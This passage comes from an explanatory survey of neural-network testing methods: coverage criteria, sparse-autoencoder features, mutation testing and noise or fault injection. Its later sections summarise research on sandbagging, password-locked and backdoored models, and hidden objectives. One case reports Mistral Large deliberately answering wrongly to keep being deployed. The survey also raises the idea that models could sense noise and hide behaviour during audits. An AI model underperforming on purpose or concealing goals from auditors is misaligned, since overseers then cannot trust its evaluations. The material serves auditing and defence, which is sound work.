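| Feature intensity coverage | One of ten sections of a component's range that at least one prompt reaches |
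| Semantic cluster coverage | One of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that at least one test prompt is closest to |
| Pairwise concept coverage | A pair of components that both exceed 2.5 on the same prompt |
| Cluster boundary coverage | A cluster with at least one test prompt that is closest to it but lies more than 8 units from its centre |

Suppose there are only three components, and two prompts give the activations (7, 1, 3) and (2, 6, 3). Components 1 and 2 each exceed 5 once, so safety feature coverage is 2/3. The first prompt covers the pair 1 and 3, and the second covers 2 and 3, so pairwise coverage is also 2/3. A tester could then look for a prompt that covers the remaining pair, 1 and 2.

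It is less clear that the components are concepts. All the calibration prompts are harmful, so subtracting their average removes whatever they share equally. The remaining differences between the prompts may be in subject, but could also be in length or style. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, since a direction and its opposite describe the same line. Safety feature coverage counts only positive values, so reversing a component could change the score.

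RACC still worked as its designers intended on three language models with about 7 billion weights each. Wei and colleagues took a set of harmful prompts from two collections, SorryBench and ORBench, and added four kinds of prompts to it. The table shows the average rise in coverage for RACC's six criteria and for five neuron-level criteria.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
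|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Rephrased copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron criteria far more on average than jailbreak prompts did, but barely raised RACC. The increases varied widely between neuron criteria. Neuron coverage rose by only 0.6% when Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to SorryBench, because it was already at 99%. Most of the increase came from criteria that count highly active neurons, patterns of such neurons, or ranges of activation.

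RACC was also useful for choosing tests. Wei and colleagues used coverage to rank batches of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed. The top half contained 110 to 115 successful attacks when ranked by RACC and 89 when ranked by the neuron criteria. This agrees with the earlier findings that coverage works better for choosing the next test than for grading a finished set.

But RACC covers only the kinds of harm in its calibration set. Wei and colleagues confirmed this by building calibration sets from two categories of harm at a time and measuring coverage on three test sets of equal size. Compared with a test set drawn from both calibration categories, coverage was 10% lower when only one of the test set's two categories was in the calibration set, and 25% lower when neither was. They count this as a strength because it shows that RACC measures the chosen concepts, but it is a serious weakness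 for someone searching for an unknown behaviour. The company would need to suspect that its model made improper promises before it could collect prompts about them, and a prompt that revealed some other problem might hardly raise the score.

One advantage of a chosen list is that developers can complete it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports 99.74% coverage of a target set of safety-related SAE features, using text generated for those features. With the same budget, generating safety-related text at random left a substantial part of the set uncovered. Even complete coverage doesn't show that the list contained the right features.

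### Limits of sparse autoencoders

SAE features are a more meaningful replacement for neurons only if they are complete and reliable, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

Rare concepts are the most worrying case for the company. Training does little to make an SAE devote a feature to something that rarely occurs in its data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features. One training method recovered all of them when its assumptions about how often features occur were right, but only 3.9% when they were wrong. The review also reports that specialised training data makes rare concepts easier to find. The company could therefore train an SAE on customer-service conversations, but it cannot collect examples of a behaviour it does not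 know about.

Even when a feature exists, it may fail to activate on relevant text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took passages that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. They tested a sparse autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures, because people judged 79% of the passages that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did.

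About 94% of the interpretable features responded to more than half of the passages, which is fairly encouraging. However, Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept only 2,061. They left out features too rare to supply 15 examples and features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The features most likely to matter for an unusual behaviour may be among those left out.

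Unreliable features do less harm in a large data set. If a feature responds to one relevant email in five, and ten emails are relevant, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With two relevant emails, the chance is 64%. If the feature misses every relevant email, FAC reports a gap that does not exist, and the company could discover the mistake by searching its emails for the concept.

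*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these failures to how SAEs choose their active features. The SAE design it studied, which FAC also uses, keeps the k features with the highest scores. Rewording a sentence changes the scores slightly, so a feature just above the cutoff can drop below it. In GPT-2, an older language model, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. A change to the training method raised this chance by 8.8 percentage points.

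FAC's SAE uses k = 20, which should help, but it has 65,536 features, so the average feature is active on only 0.03% of tokens. Huang and colleagues counted a feature as rare if it was active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and left features below 0.5% out of these averages. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about most of the features that FAC relies on.

A feature can also respond to the wrong things, the problem SAEs are meant to solve. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, give the example of a single feature that responds to fish-spawning areas, alimony payments and instant messengers. This error is more dangerous for the company than a feature that fails to respond, because FAC counts a feature as covered after one activation. An email about instant messengers would remove alimony from the list of gaps, so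 nobody would look for it.

There is no single correct list of features. Two SAEs may divide the same concepts differently, and a specific feature can take over part of a general one. Tian and colleagues describe a mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra because an algebra feature responds instead. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the concept, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in one common SAE design, several features together best identified 13 of 15 concepts. Designs that keep the top k features did better, and a single feature from one of them gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15.

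Bohacek and colleagues tried SAEs from two models and found that the results agreed on broad themes but not on individual features. For example, Llama's SAE had a feature for "Explaining time requirements and duration", and the closest match in Gemma's was "Dates and numeric sequences". They argue that agreement on themes is enough for improving a benchmark. A company searching for one particular circuit needs more precision.

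Finally, FAC uses features from only one layer. A behaviour that depends on a circuit elsewhere in the model may have no clear feature at layer 16. The company could train SAEs at several layers and combine their lists, but a circuit that runs through many layers might then appear as dozens of separate features.

FAC worked despite these problems. When the researchers flipped 20% of GPT-4o mini's relevance labels, the toxicity score fell only from 62.6% to 59.7%, still above every rival method. SAEs with 16,384 to 131,072 features gave scores between 59.7% and 62.7%. This is good evidence that FAC can improve training data even with an imperfect list, because a detector can learn from the other examples when a few features are wrong. It is less reassuring for a search, where the one feature that leads to refund promises could be missing or mislabelled.

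Supporters also argue that critics often test SAEs on the wrong task. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of methods for controlling the language in which a model answers. A direction calculated from the average activations for each language scored 84.5, while an SAE-based method scored 42.3. But the simpler method works only when someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it. *Position* (2025) recommends using SAEs to discover unknowns instead. The company is searching for unknowns, so an SAE that is mediocre at controlling known concepts could still give it useful places to look.

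## The case for mutation testing

Neuron and concept coverage record which parts were active, but activity is weak evidence that a part was tested. In the postage program, both original tests ran the faulty comparison, but only a surviving mutant revealed the fault. Supporters of mutation testing conclude that a part counts as tested only if breaking it changes a result the tests check. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to neural networks in *DEEPMETIS*: if a test set fails to expose an injected fault, it probably did not exercise the altered part properly.

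This standard is stricter than requiring a neuron to be active. Deleting a neuron means fixing its output at zero, which changes nothing if the output was already zero. A neuron whose deletion changes a result must therefore have been active, but deleting an active neuron may not change the result.

### Ten mutants of the email sorter

Suppose the company makes ten copies of its email sorter, deletes a different neuron in each, and runs its test emails through all of them. Seven copies send at least one email to the wrong department, so the tests notice seven mutants:

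mutation score = mutants noticed / all mutants = 7/10 = 0.7

The other three mutants survive for different reasons.

| Deleted neuron | Why the tests noticed nothing | Gap in the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| One that leads to refund promises | The tests check only the name of a department | Yes |
| One of two that both detect threats to sue | The other neuron does the same work | No |
| One that outputs zero on every possible input | The mutant behaves exactly like the original | No |

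If the company knew that the last mutant was equivalent to the original, it would exclude that mutant, and the score would rise from 0.7 to 7/9, or 0.78. But no finite number of emails can prove that a neuron is zero on every input. The score would also be 0.7 if all three survivors were real gaps, so the company again needs the list of survivors more than the score, along with a way to tell which ones are real gaps.

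### Mutating before and after training

Two groups brought mutation testing to modern neural networks in 2018. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight ways to alter the training data or training program and eight ways to alter the trained network. Mutations before training, such as mislabelling, deleting or duplicating some examples or removing a layer from the design, require the tester to train the network again to obtain the mutant. Mutations after training, such as adding random noise to weights, blocking a neuron's influence on the next layer or swapping two neurons, need no retraining. The other method, MuNN, alters only trained networks. Panichella and Liem describe its five operations as deletions or replacements of neurons, activation functions, weights and biases (constants added to a neuron's sum).

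Ma and colleagues found that a large test set notices almost any mutant, so they counted classes as well. A mutant contributes one point for each class in which it gets wrong at least one image that the original network got right:

score = total points / (number of mutants × number of classes)

If one mutant fails on images from two of ten classes and another on images from four, the score is (2 + 4)/(2 × 10) = 0.3.

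The experiments used two networks that classify digits and one that classifies small photographs. Test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes always scored higher than sets of the same size drawn mostly from one class. The definition of the score makes this likely, because a set of 1,000 images with 80% from one class has only about 22 from each of the others, and those few images have to expose the mutants in their classes.

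Their results for individual digits are more informative. In one network, the test images of nines detected 84% of the mutants made after training, while those of zeros detected only 16%. The zeros may have been poor tests, or the network may have recognised zeros in several ways, so damaging one of them did little harm. The score does not show which explanation is correct.

### When a difference counts as noticed

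Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce networks that disagree about some inputs. If a network trained on altered data misclassifies a digit that the original network classified correctly, the alteration may not be the cause.

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) therefore train the original and the mutant 20 times each, then compare the two sets of accuracies. They count the mutant as detected if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and at least half a standard deviation. To make the mutants more realistic, they also derived 35 kinds of mutation from three studies of real faults, such as wrong labels and unsuitable learning rates, and built 24 of them into their tool.

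Some mutations vary in severity, so DeepCrime scores a test set by the range of severities it detects, divided by the range detected using the training data. For example, a mutation might delete up to 99% of the training data. If the training data can be used to detect any deletion above 5%, and the test set any above 25%, the score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5), or 0.79.

The result of DeepCrime's test still depends on which 20 training runs the tester has. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 copies of a digit-recognition network and 200 copies of each of five mutants. They then repeatedly drew 20 copies of each and applied the test.

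| Training data deleted | Comparisons in which the test set noticed |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Tambon and colleagues stress the top row, where the test classified unaltered networks as mutants 6% of the time. That is roughly the expected rate, since a significance level of 0.05 allows about one false alarm in twenty. The middle rows are more worrying because the results there are close to chance. In DeepCrime's own published training runs, the test set detected the deletion of 9.29% of the data but missed the deletion of 12.38%.

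Tambon and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the tests detect a mutant. If 85 of 100 comparisons detect it, and all probabilities are assumed equally likely beforehand, the estimate is (85 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 0.84. They repeat this on resampled sets of training runs and average the resulting distributions. From the average they compute a ratio, which is above 1 if the distribution is closer to "always detected" than to "never detected". The mutation score is the share of mutants whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. At their suggested cautious threshold of 1.15, only the largest deletion in the table counts as detected, so the score for the five mutants is 0.2. In DeepCrime's published runs, the tests detected three of the five, for a score of 0.6. The new method gives more stable results, but Tambon and colleagues recommend about 200 training runs per mutant.

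### Smaller changes to trained networks

Mutating a trained network avoids retraining but adds another source of randomness, because many of the operations pick neurons or weights at random. In *MUFF* (2025), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues applied one such operation twice to the same digit network and got two mutants whose accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. They suspected that existing operations change networks too drastically. Reversing the sign of a neuron's output, for example, can ruin the network, and almost any test can detect that damage.

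Their tool, MuFF, weakens connections without reversing them. It replaces a weight w with

w × (1 − λ)

where λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (deletion). One version weakens randomly chosen weights anywhere in the network, and the other weakens the outgoing weights of chosen neurons. MuFF then searches for a small λ that the training data still notice, and adds more copies of the mutant until the average performance is stable.

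Kim and colleagues measured the mutants' sensitivity, meaning how well they separate a strong test set from a weak one that lacked the inputs the network found difficult. If the strong set scores 0.8 and the weak set 0.2, sensitivity is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 75%. Across four networks, average sensitivity was 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters only trained networks. Some results of 100% come from a rule that assigns that value when the weak set leads to no usable mutants. MuFF took about 6 minutes per mutant and DeepCrime nearly 6 hours. DeepMutation++ took 23 seconds, but it does not check whether its mutants are stable.

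Like coverage, surviving mutants can also guide the search for new tests. For mutants that a test set had missed, Riccio and colleagues generated inputs that the original networks handled correctly and the mutants got wrong. These inputs increased the test set's ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. When they generated tests from all but one of the mutants, the new tests detected the held-out mutant 82% of the time.

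### Do mutants resemble real faults?

A high mutation score is reassuring only if tests that notice mutants also notice real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked this in December 2025 on 86 real faults in training programs and data, each with a corrected version. They mutated the corrected versions with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, using five training runs of each model to allow for chance. For every test input t, they recorded how often the mutant got it wrong when the original got it right, m(t), and how often the real fault had that effect, f(t). They then calculated two measures:

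coupling = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

overlap = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

Suppose three inputs expose the mutant with frequencies 1, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault with frequencies 1, 1 and 0.6. Coupling is 1.4/1.4 = 1, because every input that exposes the mutant exposes the fault at least as often. Overlap is 1.4/2.6 = 0.54, because the second and third inputs expose the fault more often than they expose the mutant.

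DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. Ahmed and colleagues decided ties in DeepCrime's favour, but statistical tests that did not depend on this rule also favoured DeepCrime. This is not very surprising, since DeepCrime's mutations imitate mistakes in training programs and data, and all 86 faults were of that kind. Median overlap was still low, between about 0.15 and 0.25 for DeepCrime's kinds of mutation and below 0.20 for those of DeepMutation++, so even the more realistic mutants mostly failed on different inputs from the real faults.

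The same group then tried to get realistic mutants without retraining. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on a small digit network in which mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. The group collected 25,252 pairs of original and mutant networks from 71 training programs and held nine programs back for testing. They trained a separate network on pairs from the other 62 to predict how a fault in training would have changed the weights. On 12 real faults, its mutants were significantly more realistic than those of DeepMutation++ and not significantly different from DeepCrime's. But they were not significantly more realistic than random weight changes of the same size, so the test does not show that the predicted pattern adds realism.

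Panichella and Liem object to mutation before training because they regard training data as tests. In their view, mislabelling an example alters a test, whereas mutation testing is supposed to alter the program. They think only mutation after training clearly fits the classical method, and they doubt that even this is realistic, since no training procedure would suddenly duplicate a layer. Tambon and colleagues reply that training data determine what a network learns, whereas test data only evaluate it. They therefore liken changing the training data to changing a program's specification, which leads to a different program.

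Both sides have a point, but the company can side with Panichella and Liem. Deleting a neuron points to a circuit, while a mutant made by mislabelling emails has changes throughout its weights and points to none. If the fine-tuning emails are a test suite and the fine-tuned model is the program, the company can look for parts it could delete without changing the model's results on the emails. The deletion doesn't have to imitate a mistake somebody might make, because it only has to show whether those results depend on the neuron.

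### Deleting units to map fine-tuning data

DeepCrime's score cannot answer the company's question. It compares a test set with the training data, so the training data would always score 1 against themselves. The company could instead measure the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For one email, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct department. For each neuron u, the company would calculate

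Δ(u) = average loss with u deleted − average loss of the intact model

If deleting a neuron lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that email rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The company has one fixed model and chooses each neuron deliberately, so it doesn't need to retrain the model or use a statistical test to account for the effects of retraining.

Loss is also a finer measure than accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues found cases in which the original, faulty and mutant networks all had perfect accuracy, and comparing loss instead revealed differences in several of these cases. Average loss can still hide rare uses of a neuron. If a neuron matters to only 10 of 10,000 emails and deleting it raises the loss on each of those by 0.4, the average rises by just 0.0004. The company should also record the largest change on any single email.

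Repeating the deletions on a broad sample of other text would separate some of the survivors.

| Effect on the emails | Effect on the broad sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss changes | Any | The emails depend on the neuron |
| No change | Loss changes | Fine-tuning may have left a gap |
| No change | No change | The neuron has a duplicate or no use, or the sample is too narrow |

This approach handles the refund circuit better than neuron coverage, which shows no gap there, because deletion would separate the circuit's two halves. Removing the neurons that recognise threats to sue would change which emails go to the legal department, while removing those that lead from a threat to a promise would change nothing. The second group would appear as a gap if the broad sample contained customer-service replies with refund promises. But the first group would count as tested, even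 though nobody had checked what else those neurons cause.

### Redundancy

Suppose two neurons, a and b, each output 2 when an email threatens to sue, and the sorter sends an email to the legal department whenever a + b exceeds 1. Deleting either neuron leaves a total of 2, so the email still reaches the legal department, but deleting both leaves 0, so it doesn't. A tester who deleted only one neuron at a time would conclude that the routing depends on neither, although it depends on the pair.

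Comparison with the broad sample does not fully solve this. A neuron may have a duplicate for sorting emails but not for translation. Deleting it then affects only translation, so it looks like a gap even though the emails use it. Redundancy can also hide a real gap. If two neurons can each produce the refund promise, deleting either one has no effect on the emails or the broad sample, so neither is listed. Testing every pair would catch such cases, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, and some functions may have three or more backups.

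Deleting similar neurons together is more practical. In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) grouped neurons with similar weights in eight small image networks and mutated each group as a unit. This cut testing time by 70% on average and raised the mutation score by 27%. They treat the higher score as an error and attribute it to changing more neurons at once. One would also expect a higher score if some neurons can compensate when others are deleted individually, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

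Their other method made a mutant from each neuron, grouped similar mutants and tested one from each group. This took 35% less time, with an average error of 2%, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The method preserves the score better but doesn't address redundancy, since each mutant still has only one altered neuron.

### Cost and language models

Suppose a language model has 450,000 neurons and takes one minute to process the fine-tuning emails. Deleting the neurons one at a time and rerunning the emails would take 450,000 minutes, or about ten months on one machine, and testing on the broad sample would take more time. A 70% saving would still leave about three months for the emails. Storing intermediate results also saves time, because deleting a neuron in layer 20 doesn't affect earlier layers. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*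 (2026) uses stored results to speed up testing without changing the outcome.

The company could also start by deleting neurons in large groups. If deleting a thousand neurons together left the loss unchanged on every email, the company could provisionally treat them all as unused. It would then split only the groups whose deletion changed the loss. This would be quick if the emails depended on a small part of the model, but it could mistake two neurons for unused ones if their effects cancelled out.

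None of the mutation experiments described here deleted parts of a language model. TensorMutation used small networks of the standard layered design, and Ahmed and colleagues' real faults came from networks with 3 to 29 layers. Some recent work involving language models uses "mutation" differently. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for altered input texts, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) has language models write mutants of ordinary programs. These experiments therefore don't show how many neurons could be deleted from a fine-tuned language model without the tests detecting it, or how many of those neurons would be duplicates.

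## The case for injecting faults and noise

Deleting a neuron shows whether a model's results depend on it, but not what the neuron would do if activated. The company with the email sorter may have no text in its broad sample that makes the model promise a refund. Supporters of fault injection argue that a tester can work without such text by disturbing the model's internals while it processes ordinary emails, which may reveal behaviour that no available input triggers.

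A disturbance could expose behaviour that fine-tuning never exercised by activating a dormant circuit, or by breaking a mechanism that keeps the behaviour hidden. Random noise is poorly suited to activating a particular circuit. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along any one direction chosen in advance. Even the best of 100 random vectors has only about 4%. Noise strong enough to activate one feature will therefore usually disturb everything else far more. Breaking a mechanism is easier because many different disturbances can do it, and most of the evidence comes from models with hidden behaviour.

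### Hardware errors

Engineers also inject faults into language models for an unrelated reason, which is to learn how well a model withstands hardware errors. A stray particle or a voltage fluctuation can flip a single bit in a chip, often without warning. The effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the first bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

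*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) sorts the outcomes of faults into three classes. A fault is masked if the output stays the same. It causes silent data corruption if any token changes without a warning, and a detected unrecoverable error if the program crashes or stops. Engineers can flip bits in the network's weights and activations, in the instructions the GPU runs, or in the GPU's registers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that can inject faults across different models, tasks, internal components and stages of inference to study how errors spread.

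These experiments count any change in the output as a failure. If a flipped bit made the email sorter write "Sales" instead of "Legal", that would count as silent data corruption, and so would an unexpected promise of a refund. The error rates therefore measure how fragile a model is, but not whether it has a hidden behaviour. The company could look for one by using the same kind of tool and reading the altered outputs. Unlike in the noise experiments below, it would know exactly where each fault was.

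### Noise in the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used noise to detect sandbagging, the practice of deliberately doing badly on a test. They reasoned that random changes should almost never make a model much better if it isn't sandbagging. If it is, noise may disrupt whatever suppresses its performance before it destroys the underlying ability.

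They first measure the model's accuracy b on a set of questions. They then add a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and ask the same questions again. They raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, so one sweep tests 100 noisy copies of the model. If the best copy has accuracy m, the improvement ratio is

φ = m / b

They run five sweeps with different random seeds and keep the highest ratio. For example, if a model scores 40% without noise and its best noisy copy scores 58%, the ratio is 1.45. (For some models they added noise only to the linear layers, which is faster.)

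Most of the models underperformed because they were prompted to. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been fine-tuned to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and questions | Reason for underperforming | Ratio normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction | 1.055 | 1.450 |
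| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Instruction | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Password lock | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Note about deployment | 1.075 | 1.515 |

The normal ratios are often slightly above 1, probably because the best of 500 noisy copies tends to get a few extra questions right by luck. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, found much the same in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. As they added more noise to its weights, its accuracy on reasoning questions stayed between 88% and 90%, then suddenly collapsed. This supports the assumption that noise doesn't improve a model that is already performing as well as it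 can. The collapse also suggests that a tester needs to increase the noise in small steps, or the sweep may skip the useful range.

Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision-tree classifier to recognise sandbagging from the ratio alone. They tested it each time on a model left out of its training data, and its accuracy averaged 96.2%. Most of these cases involved models following an instruction to do badly, so the figure may not apply to models that hide something for other reasons.

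The ratio can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions. A model that avoids the right answer can score below chance, and noise can then raise its score just by making it guess. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model that deliberately scores 5% could reach a ratio of 5 with no hidden knowledge. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 means its score without noise was at most 9.7%, so guessing could account for some of its improvement.

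But guessing cannot explain the results on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number in several steps. In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was told to do as well as possible, but one of the files it read contained a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems. In its written reasoning for wrong answers, it cited the risk of losing deployment, and in one case it decided to give an incorrect answer "to stay within the safe range". Two noisy copies solved all 30 problems and never mentioned the incentive.

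### Models trained to hide something

Noise has usually been less effective when training, rather than the prompt, caused the concealment. The password-locked models in the table are exceptions, but another password-locked model was much harder to unlock. That test added noise to the model's activations, rather than its weights, while it wrote full solutions to 32 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Noise didn't improve the model's performance when it always chose the most likely next token, and even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Further training on solutions generated with noise didn't unlock the model either.

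In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to underperform on certain tasks, then added noise to their weights. The average ratio was 1.094 on those tasks and 1.038 on the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but smaller than the spread within either group. Both averages fall within the range of 1.000 to 1.143 that Tice and colleagues found for models doing their best. Models also often improved with noise after the password had unlocked them. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure to get the best out of a model. When they told models to underperform instead of training them to, noise typically doubled the score.

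The same pattern appears when a model hides an objective rather than an ability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and avoid revealing it. They then asked it questions such as what would explain its odd behaviour. Without noise, it disclosed the objective in about 0.1% to 0.2% of its answers. Adding noise to its middle layers, at the best strength they tried, raised the rate to about 0.7%.

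That is roughly a fivefold increase, which would be useful if an auditor could recognise the right answer. If the initial rate is 0.15%, the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 answers rises from about 14% to about 50%. But more than 99 in 100 noisy answers contain no disclosure, and some of those may include false statements that are just as surprising.

The model's training may partly explain the poor result. If training against disclosure gave the model something like a reflex to avoid certain topics, moderate noise may leave that reflex intact. Concealment that relies on reasoning about the situation takes more steps, and noise could disrupt any of them. This would fit Mistral Large, whose successful noisy copies no longer reasoned about deployment. The password-locked models that Tice and colleagues unlocked fit less well, because their training made them underperform without any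 such reasoning. Marks and colleagues also tried only a few settings, adding the same random vector at every token, so other forms of noise might have worked better.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested noise on models with three kinds of secrets: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. Each model used its secret when answering but denied knowing it. A smaller model read the answers and tried to guess the secret. Adding noise to the activations was "largely ineffective". A much simpler method was to start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. Methods of this kind revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. They worked less well for the secret word, but combining them with noise helped there.

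Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for *AuditBench*, a larger comparison of auditing methods. They tested 13 combinations of tools that an AI investigator could use to find these behaviours. None of the combinations injects random noise, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about it. The closest tool is a steering vector, a direction calculated from contrasting examples and added to the model's activations. The steering results are still useful for judging strange outputs.

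### Models that recognise noise

A model may be able to detect that its activations are being disturbed. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave eight models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one sentence and asked which sentence it was. With strong enough noise, all eight reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most answered perfectly. Each could identify the disturbed sentence at some noise levels that still left it able to answer simple questions about the sentences.

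They also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without noise, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise that left simple comprehension intact, most models said "yes" at least 95.9% of the time. The models still rarely said "yes" when asked, for example, whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise had not simply made them agree with everything.

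Noise could be a weaker test for deliberate concealment if the model can detect it. The model might treat the noise as a sign of testing and hide its behaviour more carefully, so a negative result would be less reassuring. Noise too weak for the model to detect might also be too weak to expose the hidden behaviour.

So far this is only a possibility. Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models directly about the disturbance, and didn't test whether detecting it would lead them to hide anything. The experiment also disturbed only one sentence, so the models could compare it with the rest of the prompt. Noise in all the weights affects the whole prompt, and may be harder to recognise. The problem also matters less to the company than to someone auditing a deceptive model, because the refund circuit isn't deceptive.

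### From revealing to locating

Even if adding noise to all the weights reveals a hidden ability, it doesn't show where in the model that ability is, because the successful noisy copy differs from the original in every weight.

The company could narrow the search by adding noise to only some layers. In a model with 32 layers, it could add noise to one half, then the other, and keep dividing whichever half produced the effect. If the effect depended on a single layer, the company would find that layer in five rounds. But every round would need its own sweep over noise levels and seeds, and an effect that needed changes in several layers could disappear when those layers fell into different halves.

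The search might also find the wrong mechanism. If noise makes a password-locked model solve mathematics problems again, the important change may be in the part that checks for the password, and the circuits that do the mathematics could be elsewhere. Finding the password check is useful for someone who wants to remove the lock, but the company wants to find dormant behaviour, which may not be behind a lock.

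Targeted injection avoids some of these problems because the tester chooses what to activate. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses it to find backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoored classifier might work normally on ordinary pictures but answer "airport" for any picture with a small yellow square added. (The section after next discusses how such triggers can survive training.) The tester has no pictures with the square and doesn't know what to look for.

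ABS runs the network on ordinary pictures while raising one neuron's activation through a range of values and leaving the other neurons in that layer unchanged. It records how the output changes. If raising one neuron makes the network give pictures of many different things the same label, such as "airport", ABS marks that neuron as suspicious. It then searches for a small pattern that activates the neuron when added to a picture. If the pattern also changes how the network classifies other pictures, ABS has found a likely backdoor, along with the neuron it uses and an input that triggers it.

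Liu and colleagues reported that they detected more than 90% of backdoored networks in most of their tests, using only one ordinary picture for each class. But the method works best when a backdoor depends mainly on one neuron. It could miss a backdoor that needs many moderately active neurons, for the same reason that deleting neurons one at a time can miss redundant ones.

The company could use the same idea to test the neurons or features that its coverage measurements listed as inactive on the emails. For each one, it would take a few ordinary emails, raise the activation artificially and read what the model writes. It would have to ask the model for a reply to the customer, not just a department, for dormant behaviour to show. If the model repeatedly offered money when the company raised one feature, the company would have found an unwanted behaviour and a place to start looking for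 its circuit.

Testing each of the 450,000 neurons in the earlier example at five activation levels on ten emails would take 22.5 million runs. At 10,000 emails a minute, this would take about 37.5 hours if the model only had to name a department. Writing replies would take much longer because the model needs another pass for each new token, so it would make sense to start with the neurons or features that coverage had flagged.

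A direction across many neurons may be a better target than one neuron, and the tester doesn't have to know it in advance. One method searches for directions that strongly change the activations in later layers, without using correct answers or examples of the hidden behaviour. On a password-locked mathematics model, one such direction raised accuracy on MATH from 3% to 23%. The search doesn't show what the direction represents, but it seems to find effective disturbances much more efficiently than random noise does.

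### Real behaviour or damage

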